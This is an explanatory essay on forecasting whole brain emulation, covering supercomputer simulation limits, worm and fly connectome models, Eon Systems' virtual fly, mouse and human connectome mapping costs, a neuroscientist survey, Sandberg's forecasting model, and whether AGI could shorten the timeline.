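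By the same calculation, a detailed human brain on LineShine would take about 15 hours per simulated second, if each neuron fitted into 150 kilobytes. Markram and Schürmann estimated in 2008 that an exascale computer would take 12 hours. After adjusting for LineShine's peak speed, which is nearly three times exascale, and for the human brain having fewer neurons than they assumed, their estimate was too optimistic by a factor of about four, a small error for a forecast made so far in advance. A simulation this slow could show a network's first response to a stimulus, but simulating one minute of thought would take more than a month.

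### What better software could save

The mouse simulation used about 1.5% of the peak speed of its nodes. Perfect efficiency would make it 67 times faster, or six doublings, but no program that depends on scattered data comes near that. Fugaku reaches about 3% of its peak on the HPCG benchmark, and matching that would double the simulation's speed. Detailed neurons involve more arithmetic per byte than point neurons, so the gain might be somewhat larger.

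More efficient communication between processors could also speed up the simulation. Feng and colleagues report that the mouse simulation used a standard method in which each process gathers pulses from all the others. CerebroSim sends pulses mainly to the processes that need them. On LineShine, this improved the whole program's performance by 59% to 262% compared with standard methods, or 0.7 to 1.9 doublings. The mouse model would probably gain less, because it spends more of its time calculating what happens inside each neuron.

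Engineers have already made some of the easier improvements. Neulite's *Publication* says its developers optimised the program for Fugaku's vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. This tuning may not carry over to the next computer, so engineers may have to repeat some of it.

Simplifying the neurons could save much more computing time than speeding up the program. The more detailed model that Zanichelli and colleagues used for their estimates has five compartments per neuron. If five were enough to reproduce the behavior of a neuron with 300, the simulation would need 60 times fewer compartments. If the computation fell in proportion, this would be equivalent to almost six doublings of computing power. With yearly doubling, the human cortex could then be simulated in 2030 instead of 2036. The Fugaku model is a good candidate for this simplification because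 branches without ion channels behave fairly simply. But the synapses would still take computation, and the saving would vanish if researchers found that they had to add channels to the branches.

Any of these improvements would bring the dates forward only once. After that, the simulation again grows only as fast as the hardware does.

### What the new dates assume

The table treats each human neuron as taking no more computation than a mouse neuron. Human cortical neurons are larger and have more synapses, so the dates for the cortex are probably too early. For the rest of the brain, the table may overestimate the computation needed. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* says that the cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's neurons, so simulating it would accomplish 80% of a whole-brain simulation. That is true only if each neuron counts equally.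 Most cerebellar neurons are tiny granule cells with only a few short branches, so they need far fewer compartments than a large cortical cell. Adding the cerebellum might therefore take much less than the 2.4 doublings in the table.

The calculation also assumes that researchers will have the data to fill a larger model. They could fill one today by copying the available cells and connecting them at random, but that would bring them no closer to an emulation. Mapping the actual connections of even a mouse brain would be a huge project in itself.

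In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations*, Jun Igarashi, a co-author of the Fugaku paper, looked at trends in supercomputers and in brain data, namely the classification of cell types, the mapping of connections and large-scale recordings of brain activity. He estimated that a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could be feasible around 2034 and of a marmoset brain around 2044, with a human brain probably later. His date for the mouse is three to six years later than the dates in the table, which consider only the number of neurons a computer can run.

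## Worm, fly and mouse: measuring the brain that is to be simulated

Igarashi was right to take trends in brain data into account, because a lack of data can hold up even a small simulation. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. An ordinary home computer can run a network of that size, yet no model of the worm has won acceptance as an emulation.

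### The worm's missing numbers

White and colleagues spent 15 years on the 1986 map. They cut worms into thin slices, photographed them under an electron microscope and traced each neuron from print to print with coloured pens, because their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the job. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the result as a composite of five animals, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and 2,000 connections to muscles. Later maps of individual worms showed that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex.

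A map like this shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. A programmer also has to know how strongly each synapse acts, whether it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, and how quickly the effect fades. A neuron's response to its inputs also depends on its ion channels, which electron micrographs don't show. Researchers can measure these properties with a fine electrode, but only in one or a few cells at a time and after dissecting and immobilising the worm. The measurements are still incomplete for much of the nervous system. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, had to infer many values from similar ion channels in other animals.

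Some signals also bypass the wiring. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that one neuron releases and others detect without a synapse between them. Biologists have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring, because some travelled outside synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

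Modellers also have few recordings to test their work against. One of the largest sets covers about 60 freely moving worms and 1,000 minutes in total. It includes roughly 150 head neurons, half the nervous system, imaged 1.7 times a second. Schons blames the shortage on the worm's movement, since its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

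Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict neural activity without modeling the underlying biology. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. If errors kept falling at the observed rate as data was added, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

BAAIWorm (2024) is among the most complete simulations of a worm. It has 136 neurons, divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. But the developers checked only five of the model neurons against electrode recordings and set the parameters of the others by grouping similar cells. They then adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the network's activity resembled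 calcium recordings, but other strengths might also match those recordings.

People who doubt that emulation is possible often cite the failure to emulate the worm. Schons answers that a small animal can be harder to record from than a larger one, and the worm is an awkward case because most of its neurons send smoothly varying voltages instead of pulses. The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and they think a well-funded team could settle many of the open questions about the worm. For these reasons, the failure so far is weak evidence that emulation can't be done, though it is strong evidence that a wiring map and a fast computer aren't enough.

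### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly is in some ways easier to study, because its wiring is very similar from one individual to the next and biologists have tools for switching chosen cell types on and off. The first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, FlyWire, came out in 2024. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images. According to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), people then spent 33 person-years correcting the software's mistakes.

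Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this connectome into a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. All the neurons have the same threshold, resting voltage and timing. When neuron j fires, the voltage of neuron i changes by

change = W × s × n

where n is the number of synapses from j to i, and s is +1 if neuron j excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had predicted s from the appearance of the synapses. The constant W is the same for every synapse in the brain, and it was the only number the researchers adjusted.

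The researchers tested the model on feeding. When a fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 pulses a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one run out of 100. The result therefore depends on the animal's real wiring, unlike the results of any human-scale simulation described so far.

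The researchers then tested the model's predictions in living flies. They activated 106 cell types in the model, one at a time, and 11 of them made MN9 fire. When they activated the same types in real flies with light, 10 of those 11 made the flies lift the proboscis, as did four of the other 95. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* credits the model with 95% accuracy, which matches these results (101 correct out of 106). That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because predicting that none of the cell types would work would have been 87% accurate. The 10 out of 11 is more impressive, because only 14 of the 106 types make flies lift the proboscis, and 11 types picked at random would typically include one or two of them.

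The model's mistakes are informative too. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting one has no effect. Another type, Usnea, is important for feeding in real flies but did nothing in the model. In Usnea cells, the researchers blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if those cells had been switched off. Peptides therefore seem to matter in the fly as well as in the worm.

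These tests covered a small part of the brain. Even the strongest sugar signal activated 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the model. The researchers found similar agreement for the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. However, the model can't learn, and its responses don't depend on whether the fly is hungry.

### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly, according to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation.

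The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Shiu, who now works at Eon, and his colleagues connected the 2024 brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events such as contact with sugar or virtual dust into activity in the matching sensory neurons and updates the brain model. It then reads a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two control steering, another sets walking speed, and MN9 triggers feeding.

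A real fly has over 1,000 such descending neurons, which lead to a nerve cord that coordinates the legs. Eon's model has no nerve cord. Its developers set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body, and separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The company compares this to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. It also calls the model's vision somewhat "decorative", because what the simulated fly sees hardly influences what it does. The company says the work doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full behaviour.

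Critics had raised some of these points before the account appeared. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain could control the body without the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the patch of activity that tracks which way a fly is facing.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group responded with an experiment, The Transmitter reported in *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The combination walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs, because the network had learned to produce the walk from biologically meaningless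 signals. The journal's reviewers considered the evidence solid but asked for more extensive analysis.

The sphinx shows that realistic walking is not evidence that the underlying brain model is accurate. This includes the walking in Eon's video, which trained controllers produce. The fly's decisions to feed or clean itself are better evidence, because they come from circuits that Shiu and colleagues had tested in living flies. But they published those tests in 2024, so the video adds little evidence about the brain. Eon could check how much the connectome matters by rerunning the virtual fly with shuffled wiring.

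A newer map makes one of Eon's shortcuts unnecessary. The MaleCNS connectome covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). By September, people had posted videos of it being used to play Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault found that most of these demonstrations didn't run from sensation to movement through an intact connectome. The Beat Saber fly, for example, was overtrained on a single song and made little use of visual input.

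Training a fly's connectome can still be informative if researchers compare it with other networks. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) reports that a controller with the connectome's structure learned faster and imitated fly movements with smaller errors than the other networks did. This suggests that the wiring suits a fly's body, but the trained connection strengths needn't resemble the fly's own. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) takes a more direct approach and leaves the connectome untrained.

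### Two prices for a mouse

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Nobody has a mouse connectome to build the emulation from. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons.

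In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping the rest of the mouse brain. Schons summarises its figures as $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years and produce 500 petabytes of images, and the project could take 17 years in all. In 2026 Schons estimated about five years and $100 million, and credited three advances for the lower figures.

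**Automated tracing.** Proofreading accounts for at least 97% of the Wellcome total, so most of the saving has to come from there. Tracing software can wrongly split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one. Correcting a fly neuron takes a person 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, with its much longer branches, can take 40 hours or more. PATHFINDER, a Google Research program trained on thousands of verified neurons to recognize what a real one looks like, rejects proposed joins that look implausible. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

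An 80-fold cut would reduce Wellcome's proofreading bill to between $90 million and $260 million. Adding Wellcome's imaging cost brings the total to roughly $290 million to $560 million. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons puts the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" and only later ones in the tens of millions, which fits this total much better than his headline figure does. He also gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If he means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, and proofreading alone would cost about $150 million at $20 an hour.

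Light microscopes can't normally separate details smaller than about 200 nanometres, and many parts of a neuron are 10 or 20 times smaller than that. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells when they add water, which stretches the tissue evenly until an ordinary light microscope can resolve these parts. Light microscopes are cheaper and faster than electron microscopes, and they work with dyes that mark particular proteins, including some of the receptors that determine how a synapse acts.

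*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) describes the best demonstration so far, in which Tavakoli and colleagues expanded a piece of mouse cortex 16-fold and traced its neurons densely. The piece was 0.00095 cubic millimetres, about 1/500,000 of a mouse brain, and took 6.5 hours to image. At that rate, one microscope would need 390 years to image the whole brain. Faster microscopes exist, but at the time of the comparison nobody had used them for dense tracing of tissue expanded this much. There was also no reliable way to cut a brain into blocks, before or after expansion, without losing the connections at the cuts.

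E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, a barcode that coloured antibodies make visible. Software can match two fragments of a neuron by colour even if it loses the branch between them. Collins and colleagues found support for the idea mainly in computer models with simulated data, and found no good measurements of how much it would help. Huffman works at E11 Bio, so he had little reason to understate the method's benefits. Reading many barcodes also takes several rounds of imaging. Neurons have to make the barcode proteins while they are alive, so using the method on a human brain would seem to require altering the donor's cells before death.

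None of the three has yet worked on a whole mouse brain. Automated tracing is the furthest along, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it makes exhaustive maps of a cubic millimetre affordable. The US National Institutes of Health has a more cautious schedule than Schons, aiming to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

### From a mouse to a human

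Collins and colleagues put the volume of a human brain at 2,400 times that of a mouse brain, or 11.2 doublings. They calculated how long $100 million worth of the fastest microscopes would take to scan each brain. The raw-data rows give estimates at two image resolutions, the coarser from Collins and colleagues and the finer from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
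| Scanning time, electron microscopes | 8 months | 1,667 years |
| Scanning time, light microscopes with expansion | 5 days | 34 years |
| Raw data at 18 nanometres | 86 petabytes | 206,000 petabytes |
| Raw data at 10 nanometres | 1,000 petabytes | 2 to 2.8 million petabytes |

The data estimates agree well once differences in resolution and bytes per voxel are taken into account. Going from 18 to 10 nanometres multiplies the number of voxels by 5.8, and storing two bytes per voxel instead of one doubles the data again. Even at 18 nanometres, disks for the human data would cost about $2.3 billion at 2023 prices. Software that compresses such images up to 128-fold would greatly reduce this cost.

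The times for expansion microscopy are hypothetical, because they combine one experiment's microscope with an expansion factor it has not been used with. If they hold, scanning a human brain in one year would require about $3.4 billion of microscopes, less than six times the price of the El Capitan supercomputer. Scanning may therefore be within reach of a government that badly wants it, but human proofreading is not. At PATHFINDER's speed, on the same reading as before, proofreading a human brain would take 18 billion hours, or about 9 million people working for a year.

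Schons multiplies his mouse costs by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome. Elsewhere he budgets tens of billions for a complete human emulation, so he must expect the price of mapping to keep falling.

### Does the cost of mapping halve on schedule?

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Over 39 years, the cost halved every 5.3 years on average. Schons calculates that a $1 billion connectome would require a cost of about $10 per neuron for a mouse and $0.01 for a human. If the cost kept halving at the same rate from $100 in 2025, it would reach $10 in about 2043 and $0.01 in about 2095.

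These dates are not very reliable, because the trend behind them is based on three animals whose neurons differ greatly in size. A fly's brain has about 125 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron, a mouse's about 7,100 and a human's about 14,000. According to Schons, proofreading alone costs around $1,000 per mouse neuron, so the fly's $100 is too low a starting point for a forecast. Starting from $1,000, the cost per mouse neuron wouldn't fall to $10 until about 2060.

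The cost also doesn't fall steadily, because mapping depends on a few slow steps and the price drops suddenly when someone removes one. PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving equals more than six halvings of the proofreading cost from one product. In electron microscopy, a method that steers the beam across nine image tiles before the stage has to move helped make scanning over five times cheaper per cubic millimetre than in an earlier system. Progress like this could easily beat the 5.3-year trend, or stall for a decade if nobody learns to cut expanded brains cleanly. Connectomics has no long record of regular improvement like the one behind chip makers' doublings, so a forecaster can't get a useful date by putting a mapping cost into the doubling formula.

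### What the wiring leaves out

Even a perfect mouse connectome would leave modellers with the worm's problem on a larger scale. The map would give n in Shiu's equation for every pair of neurons, but not the real strength of each synapse, its delay or the electrical properties of the cells. It would also record the synapses only as they were when the mouse died, and a living brain changes them as it learns.

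The only direct way to measure the missing properties is to record from living neurons, and modellers are far from being able to do that across a whole mouse brain. The largest recordings measure a million neurons about 20 times a second. Measuring all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would produce 700 times as many measurements. Schons expects whole-brain recording to remain infeasible in mammals, as do Zanichelli and colleagues, because light penetrates only a short way into brain tissue and electrodes damage it.

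Some researchers propose to infer the missing properties from structure. They would study small animals whose brains have been both recorded and mapped, look for rules that connect a synapse's appearance and molecules to its behaviour, and then apply those rules to a mouse or human connectome. A collaboration between Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google has recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and scanned the same fish's brain. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

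The plan works only if structure determines function closely enough. Shiu's results are encouraging, since one constant for all synapses was enough to predict which cells trigger feeding. But Mineault points out that wiring drives much of a fly's behaviour, while more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. Rules found in a fly may therefore fail to account for the effects of learning in a mouse.

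### How to tell whether an emulation works

Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to behave like the original for the same internal reasons. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

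Researchers could already test a worm model on data it hasn't seen. They could fit it to half of the neuron pairs that Randi and colleagues measured and check how well it predicts the other half. It should do much better than the same model with shuffled wiring. It should also do better than a model that uses another animal's connectome, a control motivated by the digital sphinx. The tests with silenced neurons and with learning, suggested earlier for the fly, would suit the worm too. If a model passed only with neuropeptides included, that would also show that emulations need them. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring the responses of every neuron in the worm for such tests, and expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

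A human emulation would be much harder to check. Surgeons can record single neurons only in tiny parts of a patient's brain, and the scan destroys the brain, so researchers couldn't go back for measurements they had missed. Most of the evidence would have to come from the emulation's behavior, which can mislead, since a simulated fly body has already walked convincingly under the control of a worm's connectome.

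## What surveys and forecasting models say

Researchers have tried to estimate when the first human brain emulation will exist. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025, *PLOS One*) reports a survey of neuroscientists run between August and October 2024. Most of the survey's 28 questions were about how brains store long-term memories.

### A survey of neuroscientists

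For the questions on emulation, the researchers described a digital brain that copies the internal causal structure of a real one so closely that nobody could tell its responses from the original's. They asked "by which year there will have existed a whole brain emulation" of at least one worm, one mouse and one human. For each species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would have existed. The table shows the median answers.

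| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median respondent gave a human brain emulation only a 10% chance by 2075, which is 45 years after the popular forecast of 2030.

The researchers wrote to two groups. The first was mainly scientists who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 33 of 273 replied. The second was people with abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 replied. Only 230 people finished the survey. Nearly nine in ten respondents came from the conference, so the sample leans towards people who study and model neural circuits.

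The response rates were 12% and 7%, so the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports research on preserving people after death, and emulation is one proposed way to revive them. If that interest influenced the questions, it probably favoured early dates.

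Respondents had to round their answers to the nearest year on a coarse list, which had every tenth year from 2025 to 2095, then 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". An answer of 2065 therefore covers 2060 to 2070, but 2125 covers 2110 to about 2137. Two people who expected a human emulation in 2108 and 2112 would have had to give answers 30 years apart, 2095 and 2125. The three dates for the worm are consecutive options on the list, so the gap between the 10% and 90% dates could be 10 to 30 years.

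The answers also don't fit together very well. The researchers asked whether someone could in theory emulate an animal, including its long-term memory, from a complete structural map and recordings of its living brain cells, and the median probability was 62%. A person who believes that shouldn't be 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200, unless they expect another method to work or have a looser standard in mind. The two medians may come from different people, but some respondents said the meaning of "emulation" was unclear. The dates are quick judgements from a 20-minute survey, and the one for human emulation is best read as "some time in the next century".

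### The slowest part decides

Sandberg built his 2014 model to estimate the date from its parts. A computer program draws random values for everything that is uncertain, works out the resulting date, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each run has six steps:

1. The program picks a level of detail from the 2008 roadmap, usually electrophysiology or a level close to it. This sets the computing speed needed to run one brain in real time.
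2. It picks a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely.
3. It picks a future trend for computing power per dollar. The trend is an S-shaped curve fitted to a random selection of past data, so growth eventually levels off. The hardware date is the year in which the budget buys enough speed.
4. It picks a year within the three decades after 2014 when serious work on scanning whole brains begins.
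5. Scanning succeeds about ten years after that, with a standard deviation of ten years.
6. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model gets the same starting year but a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The date of the emulation is then:

emulation date = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

Suppose, for example, that hardware, scanning and neuroscience are each equally likely to become ready at any time between 2030 and 2060, independently of the others. The chance that all three are ready by a given year is then the cube of the chance for each one.

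| Year | Hardware ready | All three ready |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 33% | 4% |
| 2045 | 50% | 13% |
| 2050 | 67% | 30% |
| 2054 | 80% | 51% |

A forecaster who looks only at hardware would name 2045, but the chance of an emulation by then is one in eight, and it doesn't reach even odds until almost nine years later. Even if the hardware were certain to be ready in 2030, the other two parts would still delay even odds until 2051. The delay is smaller if the parts tend to arrive together, as they might if one large project paid for all of them. But an emulation can't come before its hardware, so a date based on hardware alone is either right or too early.

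### What the model gives

In Sandberg's main version, half of the successful runs produce an emulation before 2064, and the middle half fall between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% succeed before 2040. He also tried the model with older computing data and with a steady exponential trend instead of the S-shaped curve.

| Computing trend | Runs that never succeed | First quarter by | Median | Three quarters by |
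|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, data published in 2006 | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| S-curve, data published in 2001 | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
| Steady exponential | none | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

The medians leave out the runs in which computers never become powerful enough. With those runs included, the main version reaches even odds in about 2072. The version with the 2001 data never reaches even odds, although its median is the earliest of the three. The steady exponential gives much later dates because it follows the long-run average growth of computing and barely reflects the faster growth after 2000. So even in a model that includes scanning and neuroscience, the choice of hardware trend moves the median by half a century.

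Hardware arrived last in 56% of Sandberg's main runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary by the team behind the 2025 emulation report, instead identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. Much of the difference comes from the level of detail each assumes. Zanichelli and colleagues based their hardware estimates on neurons with at most five compartments, while many of Sandberg's runs need far more computation. If five compartments are enough, his hardware dates become earlier and neuroscience comes last more often.

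Which part comes last also affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will have emulated smaller animals years earlier. If neuroscience does, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of no apparent progress, and computers might already be able to run many copies of the first emulated brain.

Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines "the author's own guesses". One of those guesses, the range of possible starting years, is already partly out of date. Twelve of the 30 years have passed, and in 2026 Schons was still presenting a facility for emulating the human brain as an idea. Dropping those 12 years moves the average start from 2029 to 2035, which delays scanning and neuroscience by six years. The median would move by less, because hardware determines the date in most runs.

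### Within decades, but not within a few years

Schons is more hopeful than the median neuroscientist. He found brain emulation absurd in 2023, but changed his mind after a year of research and discussions with more than 50 researchers. With about $100 million in funding, he expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

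He calls these figures optimistic and says costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse could take ten years longer, and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The latest of these human dates, in the late 2090s, is earlier than the survey's median. His main human date is earlier than the year by which the median respondent gave even a 10% chance of success.

In May 2026, the Allen Institute gave the same estimate of three to eight years for emulating the fly and the young zebrafish, and put a human emulation a few decades away. The institute was describing the 2025 report that Schons led, which one of the institute's own researchers co-authored, so this isn't independent support.

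Schons's date is earlier than the survey's partly because he assumes that the small-animal work succeeds and that somebody then pays for the rest. The neuroscientists surveyed had to allow for failure and lack of money, so their dates should be later even if they agreed with him about the science.

Simulations of small animals' brains will provide an early test of these forecasts. Schons predicts a fly simulation between 2029 and 2034, while the median neuroscientist doesn't expect even a worm simulation until about 2045. If there is no convincing fly simulation by the mid-2030s, Schons's date for a human simulation will have to move later too, because it depends on the fly.

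### Could AI do the work faster?

AI already does most of the tracing in connectomics. Some people think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a human can, could also plan experiments and write better simulation software, so research that would take people decades might take far less time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 online post, works through this argument in detail and suggests that emulation is decades away without AGI but could follow within several years of it. Claude, an AI model, helped produce many of the post's rough estimates.

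The case is strongest for tracing. Reviewers spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's errors in a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, and the post's author expects AGI to remove this work entirely. What remains is mostly physical:

| Step | Time after AGI | Main physical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Neurons grown in a dish take 1 to 3 months to mature |
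| Testing the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Each failed attempt means another brain to scan |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemistry and microscope time |

The steps have to happen largely in order and together take 7 to 20 months. The post gives about six months as the very optimistic limit and says the whole sequence could easily take more than a year.

Scanning a human brain with the electron microscopes used for large maps today would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $100 billion. Expansion microscopy with faster optics could reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion, if it works at the necessary resolution. At that rate, finishing the scan in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes. Technicians or robots would also have to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks, then expand, stain and mount each one. More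 machines could process more blocks at once, but the chemistry would still take several weeks.

AI probably can't avoid this by scanning a living brain, because no known method can image synapses throughout one. Researchers get only one chance with each brain, so the timetable includes tests on mice, and cautious researchers might want to test monkeys too.

The first figure in the table is the least certain. An emulation that lasts longer than a few minutes needs rules for how synapses change over hours and days. Nobody can watch these changes throughout a brain, so researchers would have to grow neurons, stimulate them, preserve them and measure the result, getting only one measurement from each sample. A million measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. Hormones, sleep and drugs all affect learning,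 so the rules may depend on far more conditions than a year of experiments could cover. Slightly wrong rules might produce a mind that seems normal at first, then drifts as if it were on medication.

Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. For example, if physical work makes up a quarter of a 20-year programme, doing everything else instantly still leaves five years. But he is answering readers impressed by recent AI progress, while the post assumes AI that surpasses human researchers, so the two disagree less than they seem to. The post accepts Schons's dates for a world without AGI.

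The physical limits are a good argument against an emulation within months of AGI, but a much weaker argument against one within several years. The post predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which would allow a human emulation in the late 2030s, ahead of Schons's date. An emulation by the end of 2030 would need AGI by about 2029, around $10 billion for scanning almost immediately, and very few failed experiments.

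Emulation would also depend on demand. The post estimates that running one emulated person would take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, while AI would do the same intellectual work for far less. People who hope to study diseases or extend their own lives might still pay, but emulation might not seem urgent in a world with AGI.

### Forecasts of different events

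Some of the dates in circulation are for a computer or a simulation, and others are for an emulation.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| The doubling ladder | A computer can simulate 86 billion neurons | 2030 to 2053 |
| The 2008 roadmap | A supercomputer is fast enough | 2019 or 2033, for the two likeliest levels |
| Igarashi's projection | A cellular-level simulation is feasible | Probably after 2044 |
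| Schons | A generic emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Sandberg | An emulation of a scanned brain | 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | An emulation that behaves just like its original | 2125 |

The first three rows are forecasts about simulation. Igarashi also considered trends in brain data, but a model with realistic cells can still fail to behave like any animal. The Shanghai group had reached the size in the first row by 2023 without producing an emulation.

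The forecasts also differ in what they count as an emulation. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, without anyone's memories or personality. The post's author suspects that it also couldn't learn, although Schons says an emulation must include changes in wiring. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists about a copy that nobody could distinguish from the original brain. A generic emulation in 2048 would therefore prove Schons right without contradicting the neuroscientists who answered 2125.
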